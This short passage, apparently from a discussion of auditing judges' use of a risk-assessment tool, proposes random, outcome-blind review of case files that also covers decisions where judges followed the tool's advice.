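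The reviewers could instead choose cases at random and judge each file without knowing the outcome. This requires experienced reviewers, who may disagree about how much risk is acceptable. The sample should also include cases in which the judge followed the advice, so that judges can't avoid review by agreeing with the tool.
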